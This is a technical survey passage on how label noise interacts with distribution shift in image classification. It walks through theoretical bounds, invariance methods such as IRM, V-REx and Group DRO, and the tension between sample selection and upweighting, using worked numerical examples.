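Suppose the weak-signal photos are those taken at dusk, and they make up 2% of the training data but 30% of the photos from a new camera. The first term rises from 0.02 to 0.30, even though the volunteers made no more mistakes than before. A noisy-label test on familiar data would miss this, because dusk photos can lower accuracy on that data by at most 2 percentage points.

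Without shift, the second term was 0.015/0.3 = 0.05. If some kind of strong-signal photo is three times as common at the new camera, r is at least 3 and the term grows to 0.15 or more. The term shrinks if all strong-signal photos become rarer in the same proportion. In this example, they fall from 98% of the data to 70%, so r would be about 0.71 and the term would drop to about 0.036.

*Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) proves this inequality for two classes, with a single constant that limits the frequency ratio in both directions. The paper studies language models that answer a query using similar labelled examples from a database, but the inequality holds for any classifier. The paper also proves a lower bound for two classes. No method that uses only source data can guarantee an excess error below ε/2, where ε is the weak-signal share of the test data,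 so the first term is not just an artefact of the proof. For the new camera, this bound is 15 points.

In a simulation, Zhu, Deng and colleagues reversed the source label probabilities in one region of the inputs and enlarged that region step by step. With 16 retrieved examples per query, the excess error grew almost in proportion to the region's share of the test inputs. The inputs had the same distribution in source and target, so the result supports the first term but does not test the factor r.

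Test inputs that never occur in training have no recorded labels, and Zhu, Deng and colleagues assign them a signal strength of zero. This limits the inequality's use under domain shift. A new camera's photos have a background that appears in no training photo, so if the inputs are raw pixels, the first term is 1 and the inequality guarantees nothing. It is informative only if the inputs are features that make photos from old and new cameras comparable.

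### Stronger assumptions, stronger guarantees

Scott (2018), in *A Generalized Neyman-Pearson Criterion for Optimal Domain Adaptation*, had already combined covariate shift with posterior drift for two classes. He assumes that a strictly increasing function φ links the two posteriors, so that

P_train(Ỹ = 1 | x) = φ(P_test(Y = 1 | x)) for every x

The assumption is that the more likely an input is to be positive, the more likely annotators are to label it positive. The input distribution P(X) can change by any amount, as long as every kind of test input also occurs in training. Label shift satisfies this assumption, and so does noise that depends only on the class, if the error rates of the two classes add up to less than 1.

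An increasing function preserves the ranking of its inputs but can move a probability from above 0.5 to below it. Suppose volunteers miss 20% of wildebeest and never report one that isn't there, so φ(p) = 0.8p. Photos with true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 then have recorded probabilities of 0.48 and 0.40. The order is the same, but a model that predicts the recorded labels will classify the first photo as having no wildebeest, even though the true probability that it shows one is 0.6.

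Scott therefore replaces the error rate with a criterion called the controlled discovery rate, under which the goal is to find as many true positives as possible while flagging at most a set share of the test inputs. For example, if a reserve's staff have time to check 5% of the photos, they can train a model on the recorded labels, score the new camera's unlabelled photos, and check the 5% with the highest scores. Scott proves that, under mild conditions, this selection approaches the best possible one as the data grow. The method requires no estimate of the noise or the frequency ratio.

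This requires that annotators never reverse the order of two inputs, which instance-dependent noise can easily do. The dusk photo certainly shows a wildebeest, but volunteers record it as "wildebeest" 40% of the time. They record the hazy photo as "wildebeest" 61% of the time, although its true probability is only 0.7. Zhu and colleagues' theory allows such reversals, but it leaves an error that may never go away.

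Liu, Li and Shang (2020), in *A Computationally Efficient Classification Algorithm in Posterior Drift Model*, keep the ordinary error rate and make a different assumption. The likelier of two classes must be the same in source and target for every input, and the source probability must stay far enough from one half:

|P_train(Ỹ = 1 | x) − ½| ≥ C |P_test(Y = 1 | x) − ½|^γ

Here C and γ are positive constants, and a smaller γ means a stronger signal near the decision boundary. If this assumption holds, the probabilities are smooth, and the input densities stay within fixed limits, a nearest-neighbour method can approach the lowest possible test error using source data alone. The dusk photo violates this assumption too.

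### Which corrections for shift do wrong labels disturb?

Many methods for distribution shift first estimate what has changed and then correct for it. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Transfer Learning with Label Noise*, examined what wrong source labels do to these estimates, assuming that error rates depend only on the true class:

| What changes | What the method estimates | Effect of wrong source labels |
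|---|---|---|
| P(X) (covariate shift) | How common each input is in test relative to training data | None on the estimate |
| P(X) and P(Y\|X), independently | The change in P(Y\|X), from a few target labels | Can be serious |
| P(Y) (label shift) | The class proportions in the test data | Usually biases the estimate |
| P(Y) and P(X\|Y), independently | The class proportions, and features that look the same within each class in both domains | Can bias both |

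The first row describes the estimate, not the trained model. Importance weighting scales each training example by its frequency ratio. Setting the weights requires no labels, but the weights apply to right and wrong labels alike. A mislabeled dusk photo gets a weight of 15 if such photos are fifteen times as common at the new camera as in the training data.

In a simple example of label shift, half of the source examples and 80% of the target examples are positive. Annotators record 20% of the source positives as negative. The recorded positives are then 40% of the source data and are all genuine. The recorded negatives are the other 60%, and one in six of them is really positive.

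The usual correction finds the mixture of the two recorded classes whose inputs resemble the unlabelled target data. True negatives make up 20% of the target and five sixths of the recorded negatives, so the recorded negatives must make up 0.20/(5/6) = 0.24 of the mixture. The recorded positives make up the other 0.76, so the method's estimate is 76% positive, when the true figure is 80%. The weight for positives is then 0.76/0.40 = 1.9, although the true ratio of target to source positives is 0.80/0.50 = 1.6. The weight for negatives, 0.24/0.60 = 0.4, happens to be right.

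The mistake is easy to miss because the weighted inputs match the target perfectly. It causes trouble when another step corrects the labels, because the two corrections are incompatible, though each is reasonable on its own. Half of the source examples then have a weight of 1.9 and half 0.4, so positives make up 0.95/1.15, or 83%, of the weighted data.

Yu and colleagues prove that the transition matrix can be used to correct the weights. The correct weight for a true class is the average of the recorded-class weights, with each weighted by its probability in that true class's row of the matrix. For positives this is 0.8 × 1.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.6, and for negatives it is 0 × 1.9 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.4. The result requires the matrix, which in practice must be estimated, and class distributions distinct enough for the mixture to have a single solution.

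Noise and label shift can also reinforce or offset each other. Suppose an input fits both classes equally well and has a 0.8 probability of being positive in the target data. If annotators record 20% of positives as negative, its probability of a positive recorded label in the source data is only 0.4, and the signal strength is zero. If they instead record 20% of negatives as positive, that probability is 0.6, which is on the same side of one half as the target, and the signal strength is (0.6 − 0.5)/(0.8 − 0.5) = 0.33. The overall noise rate is 10% in both cases, so the noise rate alone doesn't determine the combined effect.

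### Identifying the correct labels

Describing both problems as one mismatch does not reveal the correct labels. If volunteers record most dusk photos as buffalo, the data are the same whether the animals are buffalo or misidentified wildebeest. Unlabelled photos from the new camera can show that dusk photos now make up 30% of the total, but not which animal is in them. The first term of the inequality therefore cannot be calculated from noisy training labels and unlabelled test inputs alone. Zhu and colleagues could estimate the zero-signal region of CIFAR-10N only because they had the correct labels.

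Even with labels from both domains, noise can hide a change in P(Y|X). *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) tests an estimator of such changes on simulated data with numerical labels, where the true change is 1.0. The estimate stays close to 1.0 when the random label noise has a standard deviation of up to 0.5, but the change becomes harder to identify when the noise is far larger than the change.

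The missing information must come from either an assumption, such as Scott's increasing function or a known transition matrix, or more data. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) adds a small sample of examples with audited labels to a large noisy dataset. Its guarantees hold even when the inputs in the two sets have different distributions, as long as both sets cover the same range of inputs and the relations between inputs and labels are the same in both. Auditing a few hundred daytime photos would therefore not reduce the uncertainty about the dusk photos.

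Knowing the domain can also help. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) studies cases in which the best classifier varies substantially between domains, and proves that methods that ignore the domain are then suboptimal. If a dark shape is probably a wildebeest in one reserve but probably a buffalo in another, a model that takes the location as an input can predict wildebeest in the first and buffalo in the second. But the location doesn't show whether the volunteers were right, so a labelling mistake that they make repeatedly in only one reserve would look just like a real difference in its animals.

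## What does label noise do to accuracy under distribution shift?

When a model has too little training data for its size, as deep networks usually do, label noise can lower OOD accuracy even if it leaves every input's most likely label unchanged. Sometimes this happens with little effect on ID accuracy.

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, show how label noise can push a model towards spurious features. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show how a model can fail when the details it relied on to memorize wrong labels change at test time. Both papers combine theory with simulations and image experiments, but Qiao and Low's theory does not carry over well to real photos.

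### Why noise favours spurious features

Qiao and Low analyse a linear classifier for two classes, with three kinds of input feature. Invariant features, such as an animal's shape, predict the correct label everywhere. Spurious features match the correct label in a fraction γ of the training examples, as muddy water does for buffalo. Nuisance features are random numbers unrelated to the label, like the exact position of each blade of grass. There are far more nuisance features than training examples.

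The nuisance features let the classifier memorize any example, because no two examples share the same random numbers. But memorizing makes the weights larger, and gradient descent tends towards the solution that fits the data with the smallest weights. The number of examples each solution has to memorize therefore affects which one gradient descent reaches.

A classifier that relies on invariant features has to memorize every mislabeled example, which is ηn of the n examples. One that relies on spurious features has to memorize every example whose spurious feature disagrees with the recorded label. They disagree when the feature is misleading and the recorded label is right, or when the feature matches the correct label and the recorded label is wrong. This gives a total of n[(1 − γ)(1 − η) + γη] examples.

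For 1,000 examples and γ = 0.99, the numbers are:

| Noise rate η | Memorized when using invariant features | Memorized when using spurious features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 255 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 400 | 402 | 2 |

The difference comes entirely from the ten exceptions, such as buffalo photographed away from water. Only the spurious solution has to memorize a correctly labeled exception. When noise makes the label wrong, the spurious feature predicts that wrong label, so only the invariant solution has to memorize the example. Noise therefore removes much of the evidence against the spurious feature.

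Qiao and Low's Theorem 4.2 turns this count into a condition on the weights. Let w^(inv) be the best classifier that uses only invariant and nuisance features, and w_inv^(inv) the part of its weights that falls on the invariant features. Let w^(spu) and w_spu^(spu) be the same for spurious features. The squared norm ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and C is the average amount that memorizing one example adds to it. If

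‖w_inv^(inv)‖² − ‖w_spu^(spu)‖² ≥ n(1 − γ)(1 − 2η)C,

then with high probability ‖w^(inv)‖ ≥ ‖w^(spu)‖, so the spurious solution is at least as cheap.

The left side measures how much more weight the invariant features need than the spurious ones, before any memorizing. Qiao and Low assume it isn't negative, since shapes are usually harder to learn than backgrounds. With n = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the threshold on the right is 10C without noise, 5C at η = 0.25 and 2C at η = 0.4. If the invariant features need an extra 4C, the invariant solution has less total weight at 25% noise, but the spurious one has less at 40%.

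The theorem compares a solution that uses only invariant features with one that uses only spurious features, while a trained model usually mixes the two. Qiao and Low point out that a mixture can have a smaller norm than either pure solution. The theorem therefore shows that training won't end at the purely invariant solution, but not how much the model will rely on the spurious feature.

Their simulation fills some of this gap. It used 1,000 training examples, five invariant features, five spurious features, and 3,000 nuisance features, again with γ = 0.99. Without noise, ERM was almost perfectly accurate even on the minority groups, where the spurious features predict the wrong label. As the noise rate rose, error grew much faster on those groups than on the others.

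### IRM, V-REx and Group DRO

Some domain-generalization methods use the origin of each training example, such as the camera that took the photo, to discourage models from relying on spurious features. Qiao and Low asked whether these methods also resist wrong labels. R_e(f) denotes the average training loss of model f in environment e, and m is the number of environments.

**Group DRO** (distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the loss in the worst environment:

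max_e R_e(f)

**V-REx** (risk extrapolation) adds a penalty, with strength λ, for differences in loss between environments:

(1/m) Σ_e R_e(f) + λ Var_e[R_e(f)]

**IRM** (invariant risk minimization) looks for features Φ on which a single classifier w is optimal in every environment at once:

minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), where w minimizes R_e(w∘Φ) for every e

This is hard to solve directly, so the usual version treats Φ as the model's output and w as a scaling factor fixed at 1. It penalizes the slope of each environment's loss with respect to w:

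Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ(dR_e(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²]

A slope of zero means that a small change in the scale of the outputs would not reduce the loss in that environment.

Qiao and Low show with a single example why a large λ makes memorizing difficult. Let φ be the model's score, y the recorded label (0 or 1), and σ(φ) = 1/(1 + e^(−φ)) the probability that the model gives to label 1. The IRM gradient is then the ERM gradient multiplied by

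α(φ) = 1 + 2λφ[σ(φ) + φσ(φ)(1 − σ(φ)) − y]

When α is negative, IRM's update goes in the opposite direction to ERM's. If y = 1, λ = 100 and φ = 0.5, the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.62, the bracket is about −0.26 and α is about −25. ERM would raise that probability, but IRM lowers it, with a gradient about 25 times as large as ERM's.

For λ = 100, α is negative for probabilities between just over 50% and about 78%, and positive again above that, so the penalty makes memorizing harder but still possible. Qiao and Low suggest that only patterns shared by much of the data get past this range, and that wrong labels usually don't because the model has to memorize each one separately. The real penalty squares the average slope over an environment, so slopes from different examples can cancel out, and the single-example formula is only a guide.

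V-REx has a similar effect. It multiplies the gradient of each environment's loss R_e by (1/m)[1 + 2λ(R_e − R̄)], where R̄ is the mean loss over the m environments. With λ = 100, this factor is negative when an environment's loss is more than 0.005 below the mean. Memorizing a wrong label lowers the loss only in its own environment, so the next updates tend to undo the memorization.

Group DRO doesn't discourage memorizing in this way. It can slow memorizing down by concentrating on the environment with the highest loss, but memorizing still lowers its loss. Memorizing also lowers the loss with ERM and with Mixup, a form of data augmentation that trains on blends of two images and their labels.

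### The advantage on Colored MNIST

Qiao and Low tested the five methods on Colored MNIST, using small networks trained from scratch. Colour matched the label for 90% of the digits in one training environment and 80% in the other, but for only 10% of the test digits. They tuned each method's settings on a small validation set from the test distribution.

| Method | OOD accuracy (%), no added noise | 10% noise | 25% noise | Wrong labels fitted (%), 25% noise |
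|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 96.8 | 86.5 | 73.2 | 26.8 |
| V-REx | 96.7 | 84.1 | 57.8 | 41.2 |
| Group DRO | 97.3 | 84.5 | 48.3 | 54.5 |
| ERM | 97.1 | 77.8 | 39.5 | 74.5 |
| Mixup | 97.3 | 82.3 | 24.7 | 77.7 |

Without label noise, the methods have similar accuracy, but at 25% noise IRM is almost 34 points more accurate than ERM. The methods that fit fewer wrong labels also have higher OOD accuracy. When Qiao and Low trained four times as long at 25% noise, Group DRO memorized the wrong labels much as ERM did, while IRM and V-REx still fit fewer of them.

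This is probably a harsher test than the theorem describes. The best score at each noise rate is just below the share of correct labels, which fits the standard design of Colored MNIST, where test labels are noisy and colour follows the recorded label. At 25% noise, colour would then predict 85% of the recorded training labels, more than shape does. ERM would rely on colour even with unlimited data, and would fit many wrong labels through colour without memorizing them individually. IRM's 73.2% would be close to the 75% that shape alone allows.

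### Why the advantage disappears on photos

On real photos, none of the three methods has a consistent advantage over ERM. Qiao and Low used ResNet-50 networks already trained on ImageNet. The Waterbirds scores below are worst-group accuracies, and the others are average accuracies on domains left out of training:

| Accuracy (%) | Waterbirds, no added noise | Waterbirds, 10% noise | PACS, 10% noise | VLCS, 10% noise | Office-Home, 10% noise |
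|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.7 | 61.4 | 82.0 | 75.0 | 62.2 |
| Mixup | 88.0 | 56.9 | 83.6 | 75.5 | 63.9 |
| Group DRO | 84.9 | 61.9 | 82.4 | 75.1 | 61.3 |
| IRM | 87.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 74.6 | 61.2 |
| V-REx | 87.4 | 59.2 | 81.4 | 75.0 | 60.6 |

Every method loses 23 to 31 points on Waterbirds when 10% of the labels are wrong. Mixup does best on all three domain-shift datasets in the table but worst on noisy Waterbirds.

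Qiao and Low tested nine methods on Colored MNIST and PACS at 25% label noise, and the methods that did well on Colored MNIST tended to do poorly on PACS. Mixup, CORAL and Fish had the three lowest scores on Colored MNIST and the three highest on PACS. IRM and a variant of it came first and second on Colored MNIST but were the bottom two on PACS.

On Waterbirds, label noise lowered accuracy in every group. ERM's average accuracy fell from 91.9% to 63.6%, and the gap between average and worst-group accuracy shrank from 5.2 points to 2.2. The gap should have widened if noise had made the models rely more on the background, so the results don't show that it did.

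The sampling may explain this. Qiao and Low treated the four combinations of bird and background as environments and drew equally from each, even for ERM, so the background no longer predicted the class. But the smallest environment has 56 photos and the largest has 3,498, so each photo in the smallest, including the mislabelled ones, was drawn about 62 times as often as each photo in the largest.

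They also built a harder version, Waterbirds+, in which the only group information given to the methods was which of two mixed environments a photo came from. There the background did predict the class. ERM's worst-group accuracy fell from 81.5% to 64.6% at 10% noise, but the gap between that and its average accuracy stayed at about 9 points.

Qiao and Low offer several explanations for the difference between Colored MNIST and the real datasets:

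- Networks that start from ImageNet features need fewer training steps, and augmentation gives them more varied images, so they have less opportunity to memorize. (Noise in the pretraining data is a separate problem.)
- The spurious feature may not be easier to learn than the real one. In CelebA, for example, gender may be harder to recognize than blond hair.
- IRM and V-REx need environments that differ. The match between colour and label differs by 10 points between the training environments of Colored MNIST, but the corresponding difference is less than 2 points in Waterbirds+.
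- In domain shift, each training domain may have its own spurious features. Learning all of them may be harder than learning the invariant ones.

Their measurements only partly support the first explanation. At 25% noise, ERM fitted 58.4% of the wrong labels in Waterbirds and 35.1% in Waterbirds+, compared with 74.5% in Colored MNIST. But at 10% noise, it fitted 33.4% in Waterbirds and 31.7% in Colored MNIST, so memorizing was no rarer in Waterbirds. On Waterbirds+ at 25% noise, all five methods fitted between 34.6% and 38.7% of the wrong labels, and IRM fitted the most. IRM did not show the resistance to fitting wrong labels that had helped it on Colored MNIST, which would explain why it had no advantage on Waterbirds+.

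Poorly chosen hyperparameters could also hide a method's advantage. Qiao and Low tried 20 sets of hyperparameters per method, and their Group DRO scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were well below those published earlier.

### Do other comparisons agree?

Jo and colleagues started from a much stronger Group DRO result on Waterbirds, with 90.6% worst-group accuracy without added noise. Accuracy fell to 72.9%, 54.3% and 52.2% at symmetric noise rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. On CelebA, it fell from 89.3% to 66.9%, 59.5% and 54.8% at the same noise rates. Guessing scores 50% in a two-class task, so 20% noise removed most of the model's advantage over guessing on its worst group. Weak settings therefore don't explain the drop. Wrong labels may also misdirect Group DRO's weighting, because they raise the losses it uses to choose which groups to emphasize.

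Lu and Wang repeated the domain-shift experiments in 2025 with 25% of the training labels flipped. They added a medical task with 5,698 photos of skin lesions, in which the domains were four age groups of patients:

| OOD accuracy (%), 25% noise | PACS | VLCS | Office-Home | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.7 | 77.4 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| Mixup | 77.9 | 77.2 | 61.1 | 64.7 |
| Group DRO | 77.0 | 77.3 | 61.4 | 64.3 |
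| IRM | 77.1 | 76.4 | 57.6 | 64.6 |
| V-REx | 77.5 | 77.6 | 59.8 | 65.3 |
| ERM++ | 82.4 | 77.6 | 66.3 | 67.2 |

Among the five methods that Qiao and Low compared, a different one leads on each dataset, by a small margin. Mixup's consistent advantage on domain shifts does not reappear. ERM++, which keeps the ordinary objective but improves the training procedure, beats all five on three datasets and ties with V-REx on VLCS. In these results, the training procedure mattered more than whether the objective included an invariance penalty.

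The two studies' results differ on VLCS. Lu and Wang found that accuracy with 25% noise was about the same as published results without noise. In Qiao and Low's experiments, ERM's accuracy fell from 75.0% at 10% noise to 71.9% at 25%. The harm from label noise evidently depends on the training set-up as well as on the dataset and the noise rate.

In the largest comparison, the older *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2022) trained more than 85,000 models to compare 19 methods on six image datasets. The methods included IRM, ImageNet pretraining and several kinds of augmentation, but not V-REx or Group DRO. They tested three kinds of shift: a spurious feature, attribute values that are rare in training, and attribute values that are missing from it. For example, a model might see few or no red shapes in training and then many in the test.

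Wiles and colleagues also varied the amount of label noise and found that the relative performance of the methods stayed "reasonably consistent". Pretraining and augmentation often helped. Domain-generalization methods brought limited gains and were rarely much better than simple augmentation.

This agrees with the later finding that noise gives invariance methods no general advantage on real images. But the result is the percentage change from a standard network, averaged over datasets, which can hide changes in ranking on single datasets. For instance, SAGM and ERM++ switched order on TerraIncognita when Wang and colleagues added 20% noise. A stable ranking also doesn't show how much accuracy all the methods lose together.

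### When higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy

Among models trained for the same task, those with higher in-distribution (ID) accuracy usually have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy too. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" because the models lie near a rising line on a plot of OOD against ID accuracy. When the pattern holds, a team can choose a model without labelled data from the new setting.

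Sanyal and colleagues found that the line relating in-distribution (ID) to out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy can slope downwards when models interpolate noisy labels. On Colored MNIST, they trained networks of different widths until each fitted every training label. Networks with better ID accuracy also had better OOD accuracy at low noise rates, but worse OOD accuracy at higher rates.

They then trained about 400 models on satellite images of five kinds of site (the paper gives both "more than 400" and "nearly 400"). The models varied in architecture, width, learning rate and regularization. In 90% of the training images, the kind of site matched a fixed region of the world, which made the region a spurious feature. The OOD test used images from a later period, without this artificial link. The noisy runs had a 50% chance of a wrong label:

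| Training labels | Training accuracy | Relation between ID and OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 100% | Positive |
| 50% noise | 100% | Negative |
| 50% noise | Below 100% | Positive, but weaker than without noise |

The relation was negative only with both label noise and a spurious feature. It was positive when site and region were linked but the labels had no noise, and it almost disappeared when the labels were noisy but site and region were not linked.

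Results from the models that did not fit every label suggest that interpolation matters more than the presence of noise. These runs included early stopping, stronger regularization and narrower networks, so they don't show which one made the difference. Lu and Wang saw a related pattern within a single training run on PACS with 25% noise. As the model fitted more of the wrong labels, its OOD accuracy gradually fell while its ID accuracy stayed level.

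The 50% noise rate is higher than the roughly 40% in the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels. The experiment shows that the relation can reverse on real images, but doesn't establish that it reverses at the lower noise rates of most datasets.

### The conditions behind the reversal

Sanyal and colleagues' theorem explains how memorizing can damage OOD accuracy even if the model has learned the real signal. It considers a linear classifier that predicts the positive class when its score, a weighted sum of the features, is above zero. The shift leaves the signal features alone and adds a random amount to each nuisance feature. Let k be the number of nuisance features that the classifier uses, w_i their weights and ν_i the average amount added to each. The theorem has three conditions:

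- Each of the k weights has a size of at least τ and at most M.
- The shift works against the weights, so that −Σ w_i ν_i ≥ a Σ |w_i| for some a above zero.
- The highest score s of any example classified as positive is at most τak.

For every example that the classifier puts in the positive class, the probability that the shift pushes its score to zero or below is then at least

1 − exp[−k(τa − s/k)² / (2σ²M²)]

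where σ measures the spread of the random amounts.

Suppose the classifier uses 100 nuisance features, each with a weight of size 0.1, and the shift moves each feature by an average of 0.25 against its weight. The score then falls by 100 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5 on average. If the highest score was 2 and σ is 0.25, the bound is 1 − e^(−2), so at least 86% of the positive predictions change. With 50 such features, the score would fall by only 1.25 on average, and the theorem would not apply.

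Label noise matters even though none of the conditions includes it. Signal features can't account for a wrong label, so a model that fits one has to use nuisance features. With more wrong labels, more nuisance features get sizeable weights. Sanyal and colleagues prove that in one simple case, the interpolating linear model with the smallest norm, suitable noise forces at least one nuisance weight to be large.

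In a further result, they relax the limit on the scores and require only that a sizeable share of the examples have low scores. The condition on the shift's direction is more restrictive. A shift unrelated to the weights would raise some scores and lower others, and much of its effect would cancel out. In their simulation, they chose the direction after training so that each nuisance feature moved against its own learned weight. When they turned the shift away from this direction, the negative relation between ID and OOD accuracy gradually became positive again.

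The simulation is therefore close to a worst case. The satellite experiment is better evidence that the reversal can happen naturally, because its test images came from an existing benchmark and nobody chose them to work against the trained models.

### Does more training data help?

More data helped in Qiao and Low's simulation but lowered OOD accuracy in Sanyal and colleagues', although the noise rate stayed the same as the data grew in both. The results don't contradict each other, because different things change at test time:

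| | Group proportions change (Qiao and Low) | Nuisance features change (Sanyal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature that misleads the model | The spurious feature, which matches the label less often than in training | The nuisance features, which move against their learned weights |
| What the model memorizes | Wrong labels, and correctly labelled exceptions if it relies on the spurious feature | Wrong labels |
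| Are the features used for memorizing the same at test time? | Yes, they are still random numbers from the same distribution | No |
| Effect of more data | Makes the spurious solution more expensive | Gives more nuisance features a weight |

In Qiao and Low's theorem, the threshold grows with n. At 25% noise and γ = 0.99, it is 5C for 1,000 examples and 50C for 10,000. The larger set has 100 exceptions instead of 10, and a model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorize most of them. The larger set also has ten times as many wrong labels, but nearly all of these affect both solutions equally. The memorized details do little harm in the test, because each new example has its own random numbers, which rarely resemble the old ones.

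Sanyal and colleagues' simulation had one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% label noise. As the dataset grew, so did the number of wrong labels, and the classifier used more nuisance features and gave them larger weights. ID accuracy still improved, because the classifier also learned the signal better and the nuisance features mostly cancelled out on in-distribution data. Under the shift, the nuisance features all pushed predictions toward the wrong label, and OOD accuracy fell. Without label noise, more data improved both ID and OOD accuracy.

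Stronger regularization raised ID and OOD accuracy in this simulation, but models trained on the larger noisy datasets still had lower OOD accuracy at every strength tested. Adding more noisy data can't lower OOD accuracy indefinitely, though, because a linear model with 300 features can't fit every wrong label once the examples far outnumber the features.

Whether more photos help a wildlife project therefore depends on how the new camera's photos differ from the old ones. More photos should help if the new camera records the same kinds of scene in different proportions, especially photos of exceptions such as buffalo away from water. But if the new camera changes the incidental details that the model used to memorize wrong labels, more photos from the old cameras with the same rate of wrong labels could lower accuracy on the new one.

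The evidence on how the amount of training data matters when labels are noisy comes from simulations with linear models. In their image experiments, Qiao and Low varied the noise rate and the method, and Sanyal and colleagues varied the noise and the network, but neither group varied the amount of data. Wiles and colleagues varied the label noise and the size of real datasets, but separately, so their results don't show whether adding more photos with noisy labels helps or hurts.

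## Why do remedies for one problem worsen the other?

A training example can have a high loss because its label is wrong, or because it is correctly labeled but unlike most of the training data. Many noisy-label methods assume the first and give high-loss examples little or no weight, while many methods for subpopulation shift assume the second and give them extra weight. Each approach works well when the problem it addresses is the only one present. When both problems are present, discarding high-loss examples also removes rare but correctly labeled ones, and giving them extra weight also increases the influence of mislabeled ones.

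### Small-loss selection

Networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorize individual exceptions. For a while, then, wrong labels usually have higher losses than correct ones. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, built a training method on this:

1. Two networks with different random starting weights each calculate the loss on every example in a batch of 128.
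2. Each network selects the examples with the lowest losses. In epoch T (the T-th pass through the data), it keeps a share R(T) = 1 − τ × min(T/10, 1), where τ is the noise rate.
3. Each network trains on the examples that the other one selected. The two make partly different mistakes, so neither simply reinforces its own.

With a forget rate of τ = 0.2, the share of each mini-batch that Co-teaching keeps for training falls from 98% in the first epoch to 80% from the tenth onwards. On MNIST with 50% symmetric noise, Co-teaching reached 91.3% accuracy in 2018, compared with 66.1% for ordinary training. Han and colleagues tested it only on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with no shift between training and test images.

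Even if ranking examples by loss perfectly separated wrong labels from correct ones, Co-teaching would drop some correctly labelled examples because, as Sun and colleagues point out, the noise rate differs between batches. At 20% noise, a batch of 128 contains about 26 wrong labels on average but sometimes only 20. Co-teaching still drops about 26 examples from such a batch, including the six correctly labelled ones that are hardest for the network.

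Li, Socher and Hoi (2020), in *DivideMix*, let the losses determine how many examples to suspect. After a few epochs of ordinary training, they fit two bell curves to the losses, one for the low values and one for the high. For each example, Bayes' rule then gives the probability w that its loss belongs to the low curve. If w is at least 0.5, DivideMix blends the recorded label y with the network's prediction p:

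new label = w y + (1 − w) p

If w, the estimated probability that an image's label is correct, is below 0.5, DivideMix replaces the label with the average prediction of two networks. The image stays in the training set, but its new label comes from the same models whose predictions disagreed with the old one.

Noisy-label researchers have noticed that sample selection can distort the data. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* warned in 2021 that earlier selection methods perform poorly on noisy data in which some classes are rare. *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection* (2024) found that the usual selection criteria leave the classes unbalanced even on CIFAR-100, which starts with the same number of examples in each class.

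### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, used high losses for the opposite purpose. They wanted to raise worst-group accuracy without knowing which group each training example belongs to. Their method, JTT, has two stages:

1. Train an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs, and collect every training example that it misclassifies. This is the error set E.
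2. Train a second model on the whole training set, with each example in E repeated λ times. It minimizes λ Σ_E ℓ + Σ_rest ℓ, where ℓ is the loss on one example.

The first stage has to stop early, because a model that fits every training label has an empty error set. On Waterbirds, 40 to 60 epochs worked best. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point and λ with a small validation set that had group labels.

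With no added noise, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example, reached 91.4% and 88.9%. The error set on Waterbirds contained 87.5% of the water birds on land, the group where ordinary training did worst, but these made up only 19.1% of the set. Other examples in the set were also useful, since worst-group accuracy fell to 80.7% when Liu and colleagues removed the water birds on water.

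More recent methods still look for minority examples among those with high loss. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) selects the highest-loss and lowest-loss examples of each class and retrains the network's last layer on them.

### A worked example

Take 1,000 training examples from two classes. In 950 of them, the majority, a spurious feature matches the correct label. In the other 50 it points to the wrong class. Annotators then flip 10% of the labels in each group. A model that follows only the spurious feature has a high loss wherever the recorded label disagrees with that feature:

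| Examples | Number | Does the recorded label match the spurious feature? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, correctly labelled | 855 | Yes | Low |
| Majority, mislabelled | 95 | No | High |
| Minority, correctly labelled | 45 | No | High |
| Minority, mislabelled | 5 | Yes | Low |

Of the 140 examples in the high-loss set, 95 (68%) are mislabelled. The model can't distinguish these from the other 45, which are correctly labelled minority examples, because the feature conflicts with the label in both groups.

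Suppose a noisy-label method discards the whole set. Only 0.6% of the remaining 860 examples are mislabelled, but the method has removed every correctly labelled minority example and kept the five mislabelled ones. All the remaining labels match the spurious feature, so a model can rely on that feature without making any training errors.

Replacing the suspect labels with the model's predictions, as DivideMix does, corrects the 95 wrong labels but also makes the 45 right ones wrong. The overall noise rate falls from 10% to 5%, but all 50 minority labels are now wrong.

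A group-robustness method gives the 140 examples more weight, and the result depends on how much more. The table shows what share of the weighted labels three simple rules would match:

| Weight λ of the high-loss set | Predict the correct class | Follow the spurious feature | Predict the opposite of the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 90% | 86% | 14% |
| 5 | 69% | 55% | 45% |
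| 20 | 48% | 23% | 77% |

Upweighting helps somewhat at λ = 5. It triples the effective noise rate to 31%, but it also widens the correct rule's lead over the spurious one from 4 points to 14. At λ = 20, the best of the three rules predicts the opposite of the spurious feature, which gets every majority example wrong.

The reversal happens because the 95 mislabelled majority examples then count as 1,900, while the 855 correctly labelled ones still count as 855. In general, this happens once λ exceeds (1 − η)/η, which is 9 at 10% noise, 4 at 20% and 2.3 at 30%.

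### Upweighting methods on noisy data

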